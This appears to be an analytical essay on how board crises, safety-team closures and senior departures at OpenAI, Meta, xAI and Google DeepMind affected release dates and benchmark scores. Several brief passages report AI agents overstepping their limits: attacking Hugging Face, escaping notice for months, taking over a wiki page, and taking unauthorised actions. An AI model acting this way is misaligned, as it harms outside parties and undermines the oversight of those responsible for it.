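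OpenAI lost the lead again on 20 June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 against GPT-4o's 128.8, and regained it 84 days later with o1-mini. The crisis could explain all of this second loss only if it delayed o1-mini by nearly three months. A delay that long seems less likely ten months after the crisis, unless departures or changed priorities were still slowing the research.

At the time of the dismissal, OpenAI led Anthropic by 5.1 points. By 17 December 2024, o1 had put OpenAI 7.5 points ahead of its nearest rival, Google. OpenAI had gained 16.5 points in those 13 months, compared with 20.4 for Google, 15.4 for Meta and 13.2 for Anthropic. But as of 16 December, before o1 came out, OpenAI had gained 10.5 points, the least of the four.

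The o1 result is good evidence against a collapse in OpenAI's research, but weaker evidence against a modest slowdown. OpenAI could have started the research behind o1 before the crisis, and might have released the model sooner if the crisis hadn't happened. The move to reasoning models could also have hidden slower progress on OpenAI's other models. The best GPT-4o version of 2024 scored only 3.2 points higher than GPT-4 had in March 2023, though OpenAI had presumably moved some of its effort to reasoning models by 2024.

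### Staff, customers and applicants

In the messages he and Taylor published, Altman told employees on 29 November 2023 that OpenAI had not lost "a single employee" or a single customer. Pachocki and two other researchers who had resigned had returned. Altman had an interest in reassuring everyone, but staff could easily have spotted a false claim about their colleagues.

The early departures were mostly from the board, where McCauley and Toner gave up their seats and Sutskever lost his. Sutskever left the company six months later, in May 2024. He testified that he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company. Murati left four months after him. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and all but one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman were gone by about 17 months after the crisis.

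Altman's message also named seventeen members of the leadership team who he said were ready to run the company without him. At least six of them, including Murati, had left by the end of 2024. If they had left at the rate of OpenAI's recent hires in the 2025 retention figures, between three and four would have left on average, and six or more would have left about one time in ten. The comparison is rough, because senior people get more outside offers than recent hires, and colleagues may decide to leave together.

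It is also hard to tell which of these people would have stayed without the crisis. In his memo, Sutskever complained that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. That dispute began before the dismissal and could have driven one of them out even if the board had done nothing. The crisis might have made Sutskever leave sooner, or it might have delayed his exit because leaving immediately would have looked like a punishment.

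Headcount doesn't help much in measuring the crisis's effect. OpenAI had about 770 employees at the time, but didn't publish regular counts that would show whether hiring slowed afterward. A growing total could also hide the loss of a few people whose work was hard to replace.

Rivals' gains are just as hard to measure. Nadella testified that he tried to reassure Microsoft's customers that their service would continue, so at least some of them were probably worried. Altman's claim about customers also leaves out those who stayed with OpenAI but began buying from Anthropic or Google as well, and potential customers who never signed up. By 2025, engineers were much more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. Without a comparable figure from before November 2023, there is no way to tell whether the crisis made Anthropic more attractive to engineers or they already preferred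 it.

### No effect, a short delay or a slow loss

The crisis may have made no difference to OpenAI's models. The ordinary gap before GPT-4o and the large gain from o1 both support this interpretation. The late opening of the GPT Store is compatible with it, because the team building a store needn't include anyone who trains models. The main weakness of this interpretation is that the data would look much the same if every model in the first half of 2024 had been a month late.

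A short delay is perhaps the more natural reading. Executives spent days dealing with the board, their employees and Microsoft, and some of that time would otherwise have gone into running the company. The GPT Store is direct evidence of a delay to at least one product. For models, the delay was probably between zero and several weeks, based mainly on how long managers were distracted. The release dates don't narrow that range.

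The third reading is that the main damage came later, as people who had lost trust in the company left and a different board oversaw it. Sutskever's and Murati's exits fit this view, and the studies of lost collaborators suggest that the effects of such losses take time to appear. But the argument holds only if the crisis drove out people who would otherwise have stayed and their departures slowed the research, and nobody has established either.

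The change of board may have affected release dates less than it seems, because the old directors had little control over releases even before the crisis. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT without telling it. Hagey reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety committee's approval and that Altman didn't tell the board. Replacing directors who had trouble learning about releases would not necessarily make releases happen sooner. The change may still have affected employees who wanted more caution, if they concluded that a board could no longer overrule Altman.

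Microsoft could affect the choice of OpenAI's new directors but did not control it. Nadella testified that Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 possible directors and that OpenAI initially chose none of them. He objected to two other candidates because of their ties to Google and Amazon. There is no sign that Microsoft used its influence to change when OpenAI released models.

OpenAI's internal launch plans from early November 2023 would be the most useful evidence for deciding between these interpretations. If the planned dates for the next few models match the actual ones, a delay is unlikely. If every launch that winter slipped by a similar number of weeks and later ones were back on schedule, the crisis probably caused a short delay. If the slips were small at first but grew for models whose training began in 2024, a slow loss is more likely, although technical problems could produce the same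 pattern. The analyst would also need plans from an ordinary period, to see how often OpenAI missed its dates without a crisis.

Researchers could use monthly records of resignations and declined job offers to test the crisis's effect on staff. A rise starting in December 2023 would point to the crisis as the cause, especially if it was larger among people who had worked closely with the departing leaders. If the rise began in the summer of 2023, that would suggest the quarrel was already driving people away and that Altman's dismissal was another result of it. Exit interviews could also help, but people who left on good terms, often while still holding shares in OpenAI, had reasons not to blame Altman or the board.

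## Safety team closures and senior departures at OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

Between May 2024 and October 2026, OpenAI closed three teams concerned with safety or the company's mission, by some accounts split up a fourth, and dismissed three safety researchers. These events could have sped OpenAI up by removing people who checked its models, or slowed it down by driving away people who knew how to build them.

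### The sequence

- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led the Superalignment team, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. It had promised the team 20 per cent of its computing a year earlier, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Leike's complaint, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, was that safety had lost out to product launches.
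- 25 September 2024: Mira Murati and two research leaders announced their exits, thirteen days after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* notes that Sam Altman announced the Mission Alignment team, under Joshua Achiam, on the same day.
- October 2024: Miles Brundage resigned, and OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team that he led.
- February 2026: OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment and made Achiam its "chief futurist".
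- July 2026: Achiam left, as did Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams. OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one vice-president, Mia Glaese, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, also departed.
- End of July 2026: OpenAI split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, according to a Financial Times report that the company disputes.
- October 2026: OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

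Some of these exits may be delayed effects of the November 2023 board crisis. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, said in Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that the removal of safety-focused directors "sort of sealed the deal". But he also said he had considered leaving before the crisis, so the crisis may only have settled a decision he was close to making.

The exits in the summer of 2026 went well beyond safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that OpenAI also lost Altman's deputy, its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer within about a month. One source described the changes as an overdue clear-out of underperforming leaders. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he had shifted his attention from computing and models to the wider business. With so many changes so close together, an event study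 couldn't isolate the effect of the safety exits.

### The October 2026 dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, and later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Journal reported that they had allegedly shared the information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI did not say what the information was.

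The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed it to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. He replied that talking to METR was his job, according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI said the next day that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

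Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about sharing information while doing legitimate safety work. Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders can't tell whether the alleged breach was serious enough to explain the dismissals.

The effect on OpenAI's speed probably depends more on how the remaining staff react to the dismissals. If they think they could be fired for objecting, OpenAI may lose more checks than the three researchers provided. If they leave in protest, it may lose research skill as well. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks after the dismissals, which is too soon for its release date to be much evidence of either effect.

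### Lost checks or lost skill

One reason to expect a lab with fewer safety staff to release models sooner is that these staff run tests, find problems and ask for more time.

Departures could slow OpenAI's progress because the people leaving also help build its models. Goldman points out that some of the best methods for controlling today's language models came from researchers working on the long-term risks of AI. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, left in 2024. Departures could also make other researchers trust the company less. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI investor says that chief executives have to prioritise safety to keep top researchers. That is one investor's opinion, but some pay packages are in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so even a few resignations could be expensive.

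| Measure | If OpenAI lost checks | If OpenAI lost skill |
|---|---|---|
| Time from finished training to release | Shorter | Unchanged or longer |
| Length of safety testing | Shorter | Unchanged or longer |
| Gaps between releases | Shorter | Longer |
| Number of safety staff | Lower | Lower |

The number of safety staff shows how large an effect to expect, but it can't distinguish the two explanations because both begin with a fall in that number. Gaps between releases are also ambiguous because they include both development and testing. Suppose a model takes nine months to develop and one month to test. Halving the testing time saves about 15 days, but a 10 per cent increase in development time adds about 27, so the model comes out about 12 days later even though OpenAI spent less time testing it.

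The time from the end of training to release is a better measure, because most of the damage from lost research skill should come before training ends. However, OpenAI rarely publishes when it finished training a model, and the end of training is harder to define when a lab keeps adjusting a model until launch.

Closing a testing team can save a lab no more time than the testing took, which might be six months at one lab and a week at another. Losing skilled staff can also slow a lab down, and that delay has no such limit.

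### Closed teams and reassigned staff

Most of the closed teams weren't in charge of testing new models. Superalignment studied future systems. TechCrunch, as quoted by Ftrain, says Mission Alignment explained OpenAI's mission to the public and employees, although TNW calls it Superalignment's successor. AGI Readiness advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for more powerful AI. Closing these teams may have removed influential critics, but probably few of the tests that finished models go through before release.

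Mission Alignment's closure could serve as a rough placebo test because the team had seven people who, by TechCrunch's description, did not test models. If OpenAI's releases sped up as much after this closure as after the loss of a testing team, the loss of safety checks would be unlikely to explain either speedup.

Staff from a dissolved team may also do the same work elsewhere. Kokotajlo said that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. All seven members of Mission Alignment transferred to other teams. Fortune (2024) reported that when AGI Readiness closed, part of its work went to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but that Brundage did not say where the other staff would go.

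The Preparedness team is the most important case because its job was to decide whether a model posed a catastrophic risk. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), its work went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to studying AI that improves itself. OpenAI replied on 18 August that it had not disbanded the team, and that the leaders for each risk all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. TNW and OpenAI largely agree on who does the work but disagree on whether to call those people a team.

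Reassigning safety staff may change who can stop a release without changing the amount of testing. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in July that integrating safety with model development would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions. Critics answered that safety staff who report to a research leader have less power to delay a product. Both could be right if safety staff can more easily change a model during training but less easily block a finished one.

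TNW also gives the argument that a central safety team should be split up because it can become a place where others file warnings and then ignore them. Researchers could tell whether this happened at OpenAI from its records of which releases safety staff had opposed and what managers then did, but not from an organisation chart.

### How many safety staff left

Kokotajlo's count of OpenAI's long-term safety staff appears to be the only detailed public one. He estimated that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. He said people left individually and steadily during that year.

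The loss of 14 of the 30 people in eight months is much larger than ordinary turnover would explain. According to SignalFire's 2025 figures, OpenAI kept 67 per cent of its recent hires over two years. At that rate, about four of the 30 would have left in eight months. The figures cover the whole company, but ordinary turnover in this group would have to be more than three times as high to explain the loss.

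Kokotajlo's count is a poor measure of how much safety work OpenAI did. It leaves out new recruits and staff who worked on the safety of existing products. Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, had left four months before the interview, so his figure for those remaining may be slightly out of date. OpenAI defended its safety record in its reply to Goldman, but the reply, as published, included no competing number.

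Staff counts have become harder to interpret since then because AI systems do some of the research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. If an agent-workday contributed as much as a human workday, people would supply 24 per cent of the total effort. Losing a tenth of the staff would reduce that total by 2.4 per cent if their agents kept working, but by 10 per cent if their agents stopped too. An agent-workday may also contribute much less than a human workday, especially when the work is deciding whether a model is safe to release.

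### Testing time

GPT-4 is one of the few models whose training end date OpenAI has disclosed. It finished training in August 2022 and came out on 14 March 2023, 195 to 225 days later. OpenAI spent about six months of that time making the model safer and testing it.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had previously taken months. OpenAI attributed the shorter times to efficiencies, including automated tests.

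These figures exaggerate the fall because they don't all measure the same thing. The six months for GPT-4 included changing the model in response to problems, while the week for GPT-4o covered one set of tests. Automation can also shorten testing without making it less thorough. Even so, an outside tester who has days instead of months can investigate fewer unexpected results. Automated tests also mostly find problems that someone thought to test for.

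Superalignment's closure can't explain the rushed tests of GPT-4o, because OpenAI released the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Sutskever and Leike announced that they were leaving. Pressure to release quickly could have both shortened the tests and driven safety staff away. If so, an analyst who looked only at the order of later events would wrongly attribute shorter tests to the departures.

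OpenAI released o3 almost four months after announcing it, but the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with the model. OpenAI may have kept changing o3 until shortly before release, which would have delayed testers' access to the final version. A study that measured only the time between announcement and release would have missed how little time some testers had.

### Late and missing system cards

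OpenAI usually reports its safety tests in a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and the measures against them. It published GPT-4o's card on 8 August 2024, 87 days after releasing the model. In February 2025 it launched deep research, a tool that researches the web and writes reports, and published the card 23 days later. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

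A late system card is only weak evidence that a lab ran fewer tests. A lab can finish its tests and take weeks to write them up, or publish a polished card after hurried tests. But a late card prevents outsiders from finding flaws in the tests before people start using the model.

In April 2025 OpenAI did not write a system card for a new model, but by the autumn of 2026 it was publishing cards regularly, and that October it wrote one for an update to two existing models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research and devotes 28 pages to whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI then published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October; *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October; and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, within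 days of that model's release.

This improvement would be surprising if departures had steadily reduced OpenAI's ability to test models. The company could have replaced the staff who left, automated their work, or assigned more people to testing after the summer's incidents. The cards don't show how many staff worked on them or how long the tests took. Balesni had been working on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, so a decline in the monitoring tests in later cards would be a more specific sign of lost skill than fewer cards would be.

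### Release gaps

The gap between OpenAI's new best scores was 392 days just before the Superalignment team closed, and averaged 65 days from September 2024. This is consistent with the idea that losing checks sped up progress, but reasoning models arrived in the same period and other labs sped up too.

Faster releases may also have caused some of the reorganisations. Gizmodo quotes Chen explaining the July 2026 merger by saying that OpenAI was training models faster, with much shorter release cycles, and that safety work had become harder to coordinate. Chen had reasons to present the change favourably, but the release dates support the claim that OpenAI was already moving faster before the merger.

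The evidence for a slowdown has a similar problem. OpenAI's unusually long gap without a new best score in 2026 began on 23 April and had already lasted 69 days by the start of July. The summer's safety exits and reorganisation came after that, so they could have prolonged the gap but can't have started it.

### Models delayed on safety grounds in 2026

OpenAI's statements give a reason for part of the slowdown. On 7 August, about a week after the reported split of the Preparedness team, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The two-week training pause that OpenAI disclosed on 18 August was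 its first pause of parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the critical threshold.

If OpenAI released Astra on the date of its system card, the release came no more than 27 days after the first warning. The delay was therefore shorter than 27 days, unless OpenAI was already holding the model back before 7 August. At 14 ECI points a year, scores rise by about 1 point in 27 days, which is far too little to detect. In September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's safety standards. In November, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

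This is hard to explain if closing safety teams removes a lab's safety constraints. One reason the constraints still worked is that some were written rules. Fortune notes that the Preparedness Framework had already committed OpenAI to pausing development when a model reached the critical threshold. A policy can stay in effect after the team that applied it is gone, at least while managers are willing to follow it. OpenAI was also under outside pressure in August, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

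The delays don't show that the old team was unnecessary, because with an independent Preparedness team OpenAI might have recognised Astra's abilities earlier or waited longer before release. But according to TNW, the agents' escape went unnoticed for months while the Preparedness team still existed, so a dedicated team was evidently not enough to prevent it.

Researchers outside the safety teams can also act as a check. Curi reports that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers criticised the group. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work more closely with state lawmakers on regulation. A company spokesperson said OpenAI's policies mainly reflect what it sees in its own technology. If staff have this much influence, OpenAI could lose most of a safety team and still face strong internal opposition to a risky release.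 The October dismissals might weaken that opposition more than an earlier closure did, because they affect what people in every team think they can safely say.

The delays also don't support the idea that OpenAI lost research skill when its safety leaders left. Astra triggered the August delay because it was too capable at cyberattacks, which does not suggest that research was failing. An event study that ignored this reason would find that releases slowed after the departures and might blame them for it. An analyst should record the lab's stated reason for each delay and estimate how late the model would have been without it.

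GPT-6.1 is harder to classify. Poorer safety research could have produced a model that ignored restrictions, which OpenAI then had to hold back. If so, losing safety staff would first speed up a lab and later slow it down, as problems the staff might have prevented began to delay releases. Anthropic is a useful comparison because it has attracted many of OpenAI's leavers and kept most of its own recent hires. But it also paused some training in 2026 after its Claude models took unauthorised actions. This suggests that more capable agents were harder to control at both labs, so OpenAI would probably have faced some delay even if its safety staff had stayed.

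TNW proposed judging the new structure by whether OpenAI would announce its next pause itself or leave others to discover it. OpenAI announced the September pause, but Fortune had reported earlier that month that the company failed to disclose another incident, in which its agents took over a page on a German wiki. Announced delays are therefore an incomplete record of how OpenAI handles safety problems. Cases in which someone raised a concern and the model was still released on time would be better evidence of lost checks, but OpenAI has the least reason to publish those.

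## Leadership changes at Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman while the company had the best model in the world. Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind were in weaker positions when they changed leaders, so poor results may have caused the changes.

The table shows how far behind the frontier each lab's main models were at release, calculated from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

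| Model | Release date | ECI | Lag, months | Points behind the best released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Llama 4 Maverick | 6 April 2025 | 133.0 | 6.8 | 11.6 |
| Meta: Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 152.6 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | 154.3 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | 155.2 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| xAI: Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 146.9 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| xAI: Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 | 152.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
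| xAI: Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 153.9 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| xAI: Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 156.2 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 154.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 154.4 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 157.1 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

In the last two columns, a lag of months can correspond to a small gap in points. Grok 4 was nearly three months behind OpenAI but only 0.6 points behind, because OpenAI had improved so little in that time. Muse Spark 1.2's lag was 6.0 months, but it would have been 7.8 months if the model had scored 0.1 points less, because it scored just 0.09 points more than GPT-5.2 Pro.

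### Meta

The main events at Meta were:

- April 2025: Meta released Llama 4 to a poor reception. Developers found that the version Meta had entered on a popular chat leaderboard was different from the one they could download. Meta also postponed Behemoth, the largest model in the series.
- June 2025: Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. On 30 June, Mark Zuckerberg put Wang in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
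- October 2025: Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division.
- November 2025: Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and the founder of its long-term research group, confirmed that he was leaving to start a company.
- April 2026: Meta released Muse Spark, its first flagship model since Llama 4.

Meta probably reorganised because of Llama 4. LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved in the model. LeCun had reasons to dislike the new structure, but the dates fit his account, since Meta hired Wang about two months after the model's release. The layoffs and LeCun's exit came later, so they can't explain Llama 4's low score.

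Llama 4's weakness may have come from earlier staff losses, since most of the first Llama paper's authors had left Meta by May 2025. If so, the staff losses led to a poor model, which led to new leaders, and an event study dated to June 2025 would start partway through that sequence.

Meta then released no flagship model for 367 days, until Muse Spark. Its four earlier gaps between flagships, from the first LLaMA model to Llama 4, averaged 193 days with a standard deviation of 87. The wait for Muse Spark was 174 days longer than that average, or about 1.8 standard errors. This is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, which would require about 3.2 standard errors with only four earlier gaps. The reorganisation is still the most likely reason for most of the wait, because Meta dropped the Llama line and had a largely new team build its successor. By the day before Muse Spark's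 release, Meta's lag had grown to almost 19 months.

Regression to the mean could explain much of the recovery. The best models of the Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 generations came out 12.6, 5.1 and 1.0 points behind the frontier, an average of 6.2. Llama 4 was 11.6 points behind and Muse Spark was 6.0 behind, so Muse Spark only brought Meta back to its old average. How much credit that leaves for new leadership and spending depends on how much of Llama 4's shortfall would have persisted:

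| Share of Llama 4's extra shortfall that would have persisted | Expected gap without the changes, points | Improvement left to explain, points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| Half | 8.9 | 2.9 |
| All | 11.6 | 5.6 |

An average of three models is very rough, and nobody knows which row is right. But even the estimate in the last row is less than half of the 11.7 points attributed to the reorganisation using the synthetic control built from Alibaba and Mistral.

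The remaining improvement is hard to divide between leadership and spending because the new leaders came with new spending. The Scale AI deal and the large pay offers were part of the reorganisation, so any gains from them count towards its effect. But Meta had already planned much of its data-centre spending. Its capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2025, before Llama 4 came out, Zuckerberg had announced plans to spend $60 billion to $65 billion that year. Roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the increase would therefore probably have happened under the old leaders. A study that credited Wang with everything the extra chips made possible would exaggerate the effect of the new leadership. The figures cover all of Meta, including the systems that rank posts and advertisements, so they don't show how much computing Muse Spark used.

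Meta has lost some of this ground since April 2026. Its best score rose by 2.6 points in the 119 days between Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.2, a rate of 8 points a year compared with 14 for the frontier. Both scores have 90 per cent intervals at least 4 points wide, so the slower pace could be noise.

Meta does better on other measures. On the index run by Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 8 points higher than the first version, with the largest improvements in coding, scientific reasoning and knowledge. Muse Spark 1.2 then came fifth on a test of professional tasks, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Meta also told Fortune (2026) that its focus was on strong models "at very low cost", and the ECI doesn't measure cost. A lab that chooses cheaper models over the best possible score will have a longer lag even if its research is going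 well.

The most defensible conclusion is that weak results led to the change of leadership, that the change probably delayed Meta's next flagship by several months, and that the flagship was about as competitive as Meta's models had been before Llama 4. The new leaders may have prevented a much worse result, but only if Llama 4 reflected a lasting problem.

### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven other people. Kyle Kosic moved to OpenAI in 2024, and Christian Szegedy left in February 2025. Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm, and Greg Yang stepped back in January 2026 because of illness. On 2 February 2026, Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, announced that it had acquired xAI. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their exits about a week later. According to press reports, the other five cofounders had left by the end of March, leaving Musk as the only founder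 still at the company.

Most of the exits came before xAI's lag rose sharply. xAI was 2.8 months behind with Grok 4 and 3.0 months behind with Grok 4.20, which came out a week after Wu and Ba left. The lag then rose to 6.9 months with Grok 4.5 in July. This is roughly what we should expect if losing the founders hurt xAI, because Grok 4.20 must have been nearly finished when Wu and Ba left, and any damage should appear in the models trained afterwards.

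The gap in points began to widen earlier, growing from 0.6 with Grok 4 to 4.1 with Grok 4.20, before the February exits could have had much effect. Either the earlier exits had already slowed xAI, or Grok 4 was an unusually good model. Grok 3 was 3.6 points behind the frontier at its launch in February 2025, so Grok 4 looks like the exception. On this measure, xAI had returned to its usual position by February 2026 and fell below it only afterwards.

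xAI was also missing its own targets before the founders' last exits. Musk had promised Grok 5 by the end of 2025 and in November postponed it to early 2026, but xAI was still releasing versions of Grok 4 in August. Musk described the February departures as part of a reorganisation, and said in March that xAI had not been built right the first time and was being rebuilt. Slow progress may therefore have caused some of the exits. People might also have left because they could see that the next model was in trouble, in which case the exits would come before the bad scores without having caused them.

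The apparent start of xAI's decline also depends on whether we count Grok 4.3 Beta, released in April. It scored 149.2, almost 3 points less than Grok 4.20, and was 8.3 months behind the frontier. If we count it as xAI's newest model, the decline appears to start in April, within weeks of the last exits. But it didn't replace Grok 4.20 as xAI's best model, and a beta may be a poor guide to what a lab can build. Without it, the first evidence of a decline is from July, almost three months later.

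SpaceX announced the merger about a week before Wu and Ba left, so its effect on xAI can't be separated from the effect of their exits. The merger could have helped xAI by giving it access to more money, or slowed it by taking up managers' time.

The slide is also small compared with the uncertainty. xAI's gap was 4.1 points in February, 8.6 in July and 6.3 in August, a net increase of 2.2 points, while the 90 per cent interval for Grok 4.20 alone is 4.8 points wide. Studies of lost colleagues in other settings suggest that losing a tenth of a lab's researchers might set it back by up to 2.4 points in a year. Eleven founders are far less than a tenth of xAI's staff, although they were among its most senior people. An effect of 2.2 points is therefore possible but would be surprisingly large and quick.

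The founders' exits probably did some harm, but the record can't show whether they slowed the lab down or whether it was already slowing and lost its founders partly for that reason. The dates only rule out the July slide as a cause of the exits, since all the founders had left by then.

### Google DeepMind

On 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, which he co-founded, and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice-president reporting to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Jeff Dean, a senior Google scientist, left the same day after 27 years at the company to start an AI venture, according to Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*.

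Google presented the change as a sign of strength. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced it in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Pichai said the changes would speed up work towards artificial general intelligence, and pointed out that Gemini had more than 950 million monthly users, as Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* reported. Hassabis told staff that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". A Google spokesperson said his role had expanded and denied that power was moving from London to California.

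People inside the company gave a less flattering explanation. Nolan's *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines and that three DeepMind engineers blamed Google for not prioritising coding enough. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report based on interviews with seven people who knew about Gemini's development, ties the reorganisation to Google's effort to regain the lead. In April, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had told hundreds of DeepMind employees to move faster. By August, Google had delayed its next flagship by two months because internal tests showed that it was still behind rivals in areas such as coding.

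These two accounts are compatible. Hassabis may have wanted to spend less time on management, and Google may have agreed more readily because the next model was late. The change is very unlikely to have caused the delays, since Google had missed the deadlines before it was made.

Earlier changes by Google's managers could still have caused the delays. One engineer told Nolan that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. If this slowed decisions, the shock began before 5 August and the missed deadlines were partly its result. Several prominent researchers had also left by then, including John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold and went to Anthropic. Their departures may not have affected Gemini much if they were still working mainly on biology. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) mentions a July report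 that poor morale had contributed to the delay. The exits, the reorganisation or a public dispute with staff over defence contracts could have caused the poor morale.

DeepMind's lag also looks less alarming when compared with its own history. By 5 August 2026, the frontier had been ahead of DeepMind's best model for 7.8 months. It had been ahead for 7.1 months on the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, and DeepMind then took the lead without changing its chief executive. Gemini 3 Pro's record lasted only 23 days, and a comparison that starts from a lab's best moment will almost certainly show a decline. The missed deadlines and the strength of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models seem to have mattered more to Google than the lag itself.

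Eight days after the change, DeepMind released Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored 157.1 and beat the lab's previous best by 2.5 points. The model must have been almost ready by the time of the change, so Kavukcuoglu's promotion can't have had much to do with it. Google then showed a new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September and released it to the public on 13 October. Mills notes that Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Pichai had been expected to release in June, never came out.

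Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Argon an ECI score of 166, compared with 157 for Gemini 3.8 Flash in early September. Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 and was 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Argon brought Google closer to the frontier than at any time since February. If OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the date of its system card, Argon's lag was at least 40 days at its public release and at least 27 days at its release to partners.

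The comparison with Astra depends on when Epoch AI calculated the scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra's first score as 166 and Fable 5.1's as 164. By late October, Epoch AI had re-estimated them at 169 and 166. Anyone who compared Argon's score with Astra's original score would have concluded that Google had caught up with OpenAI.

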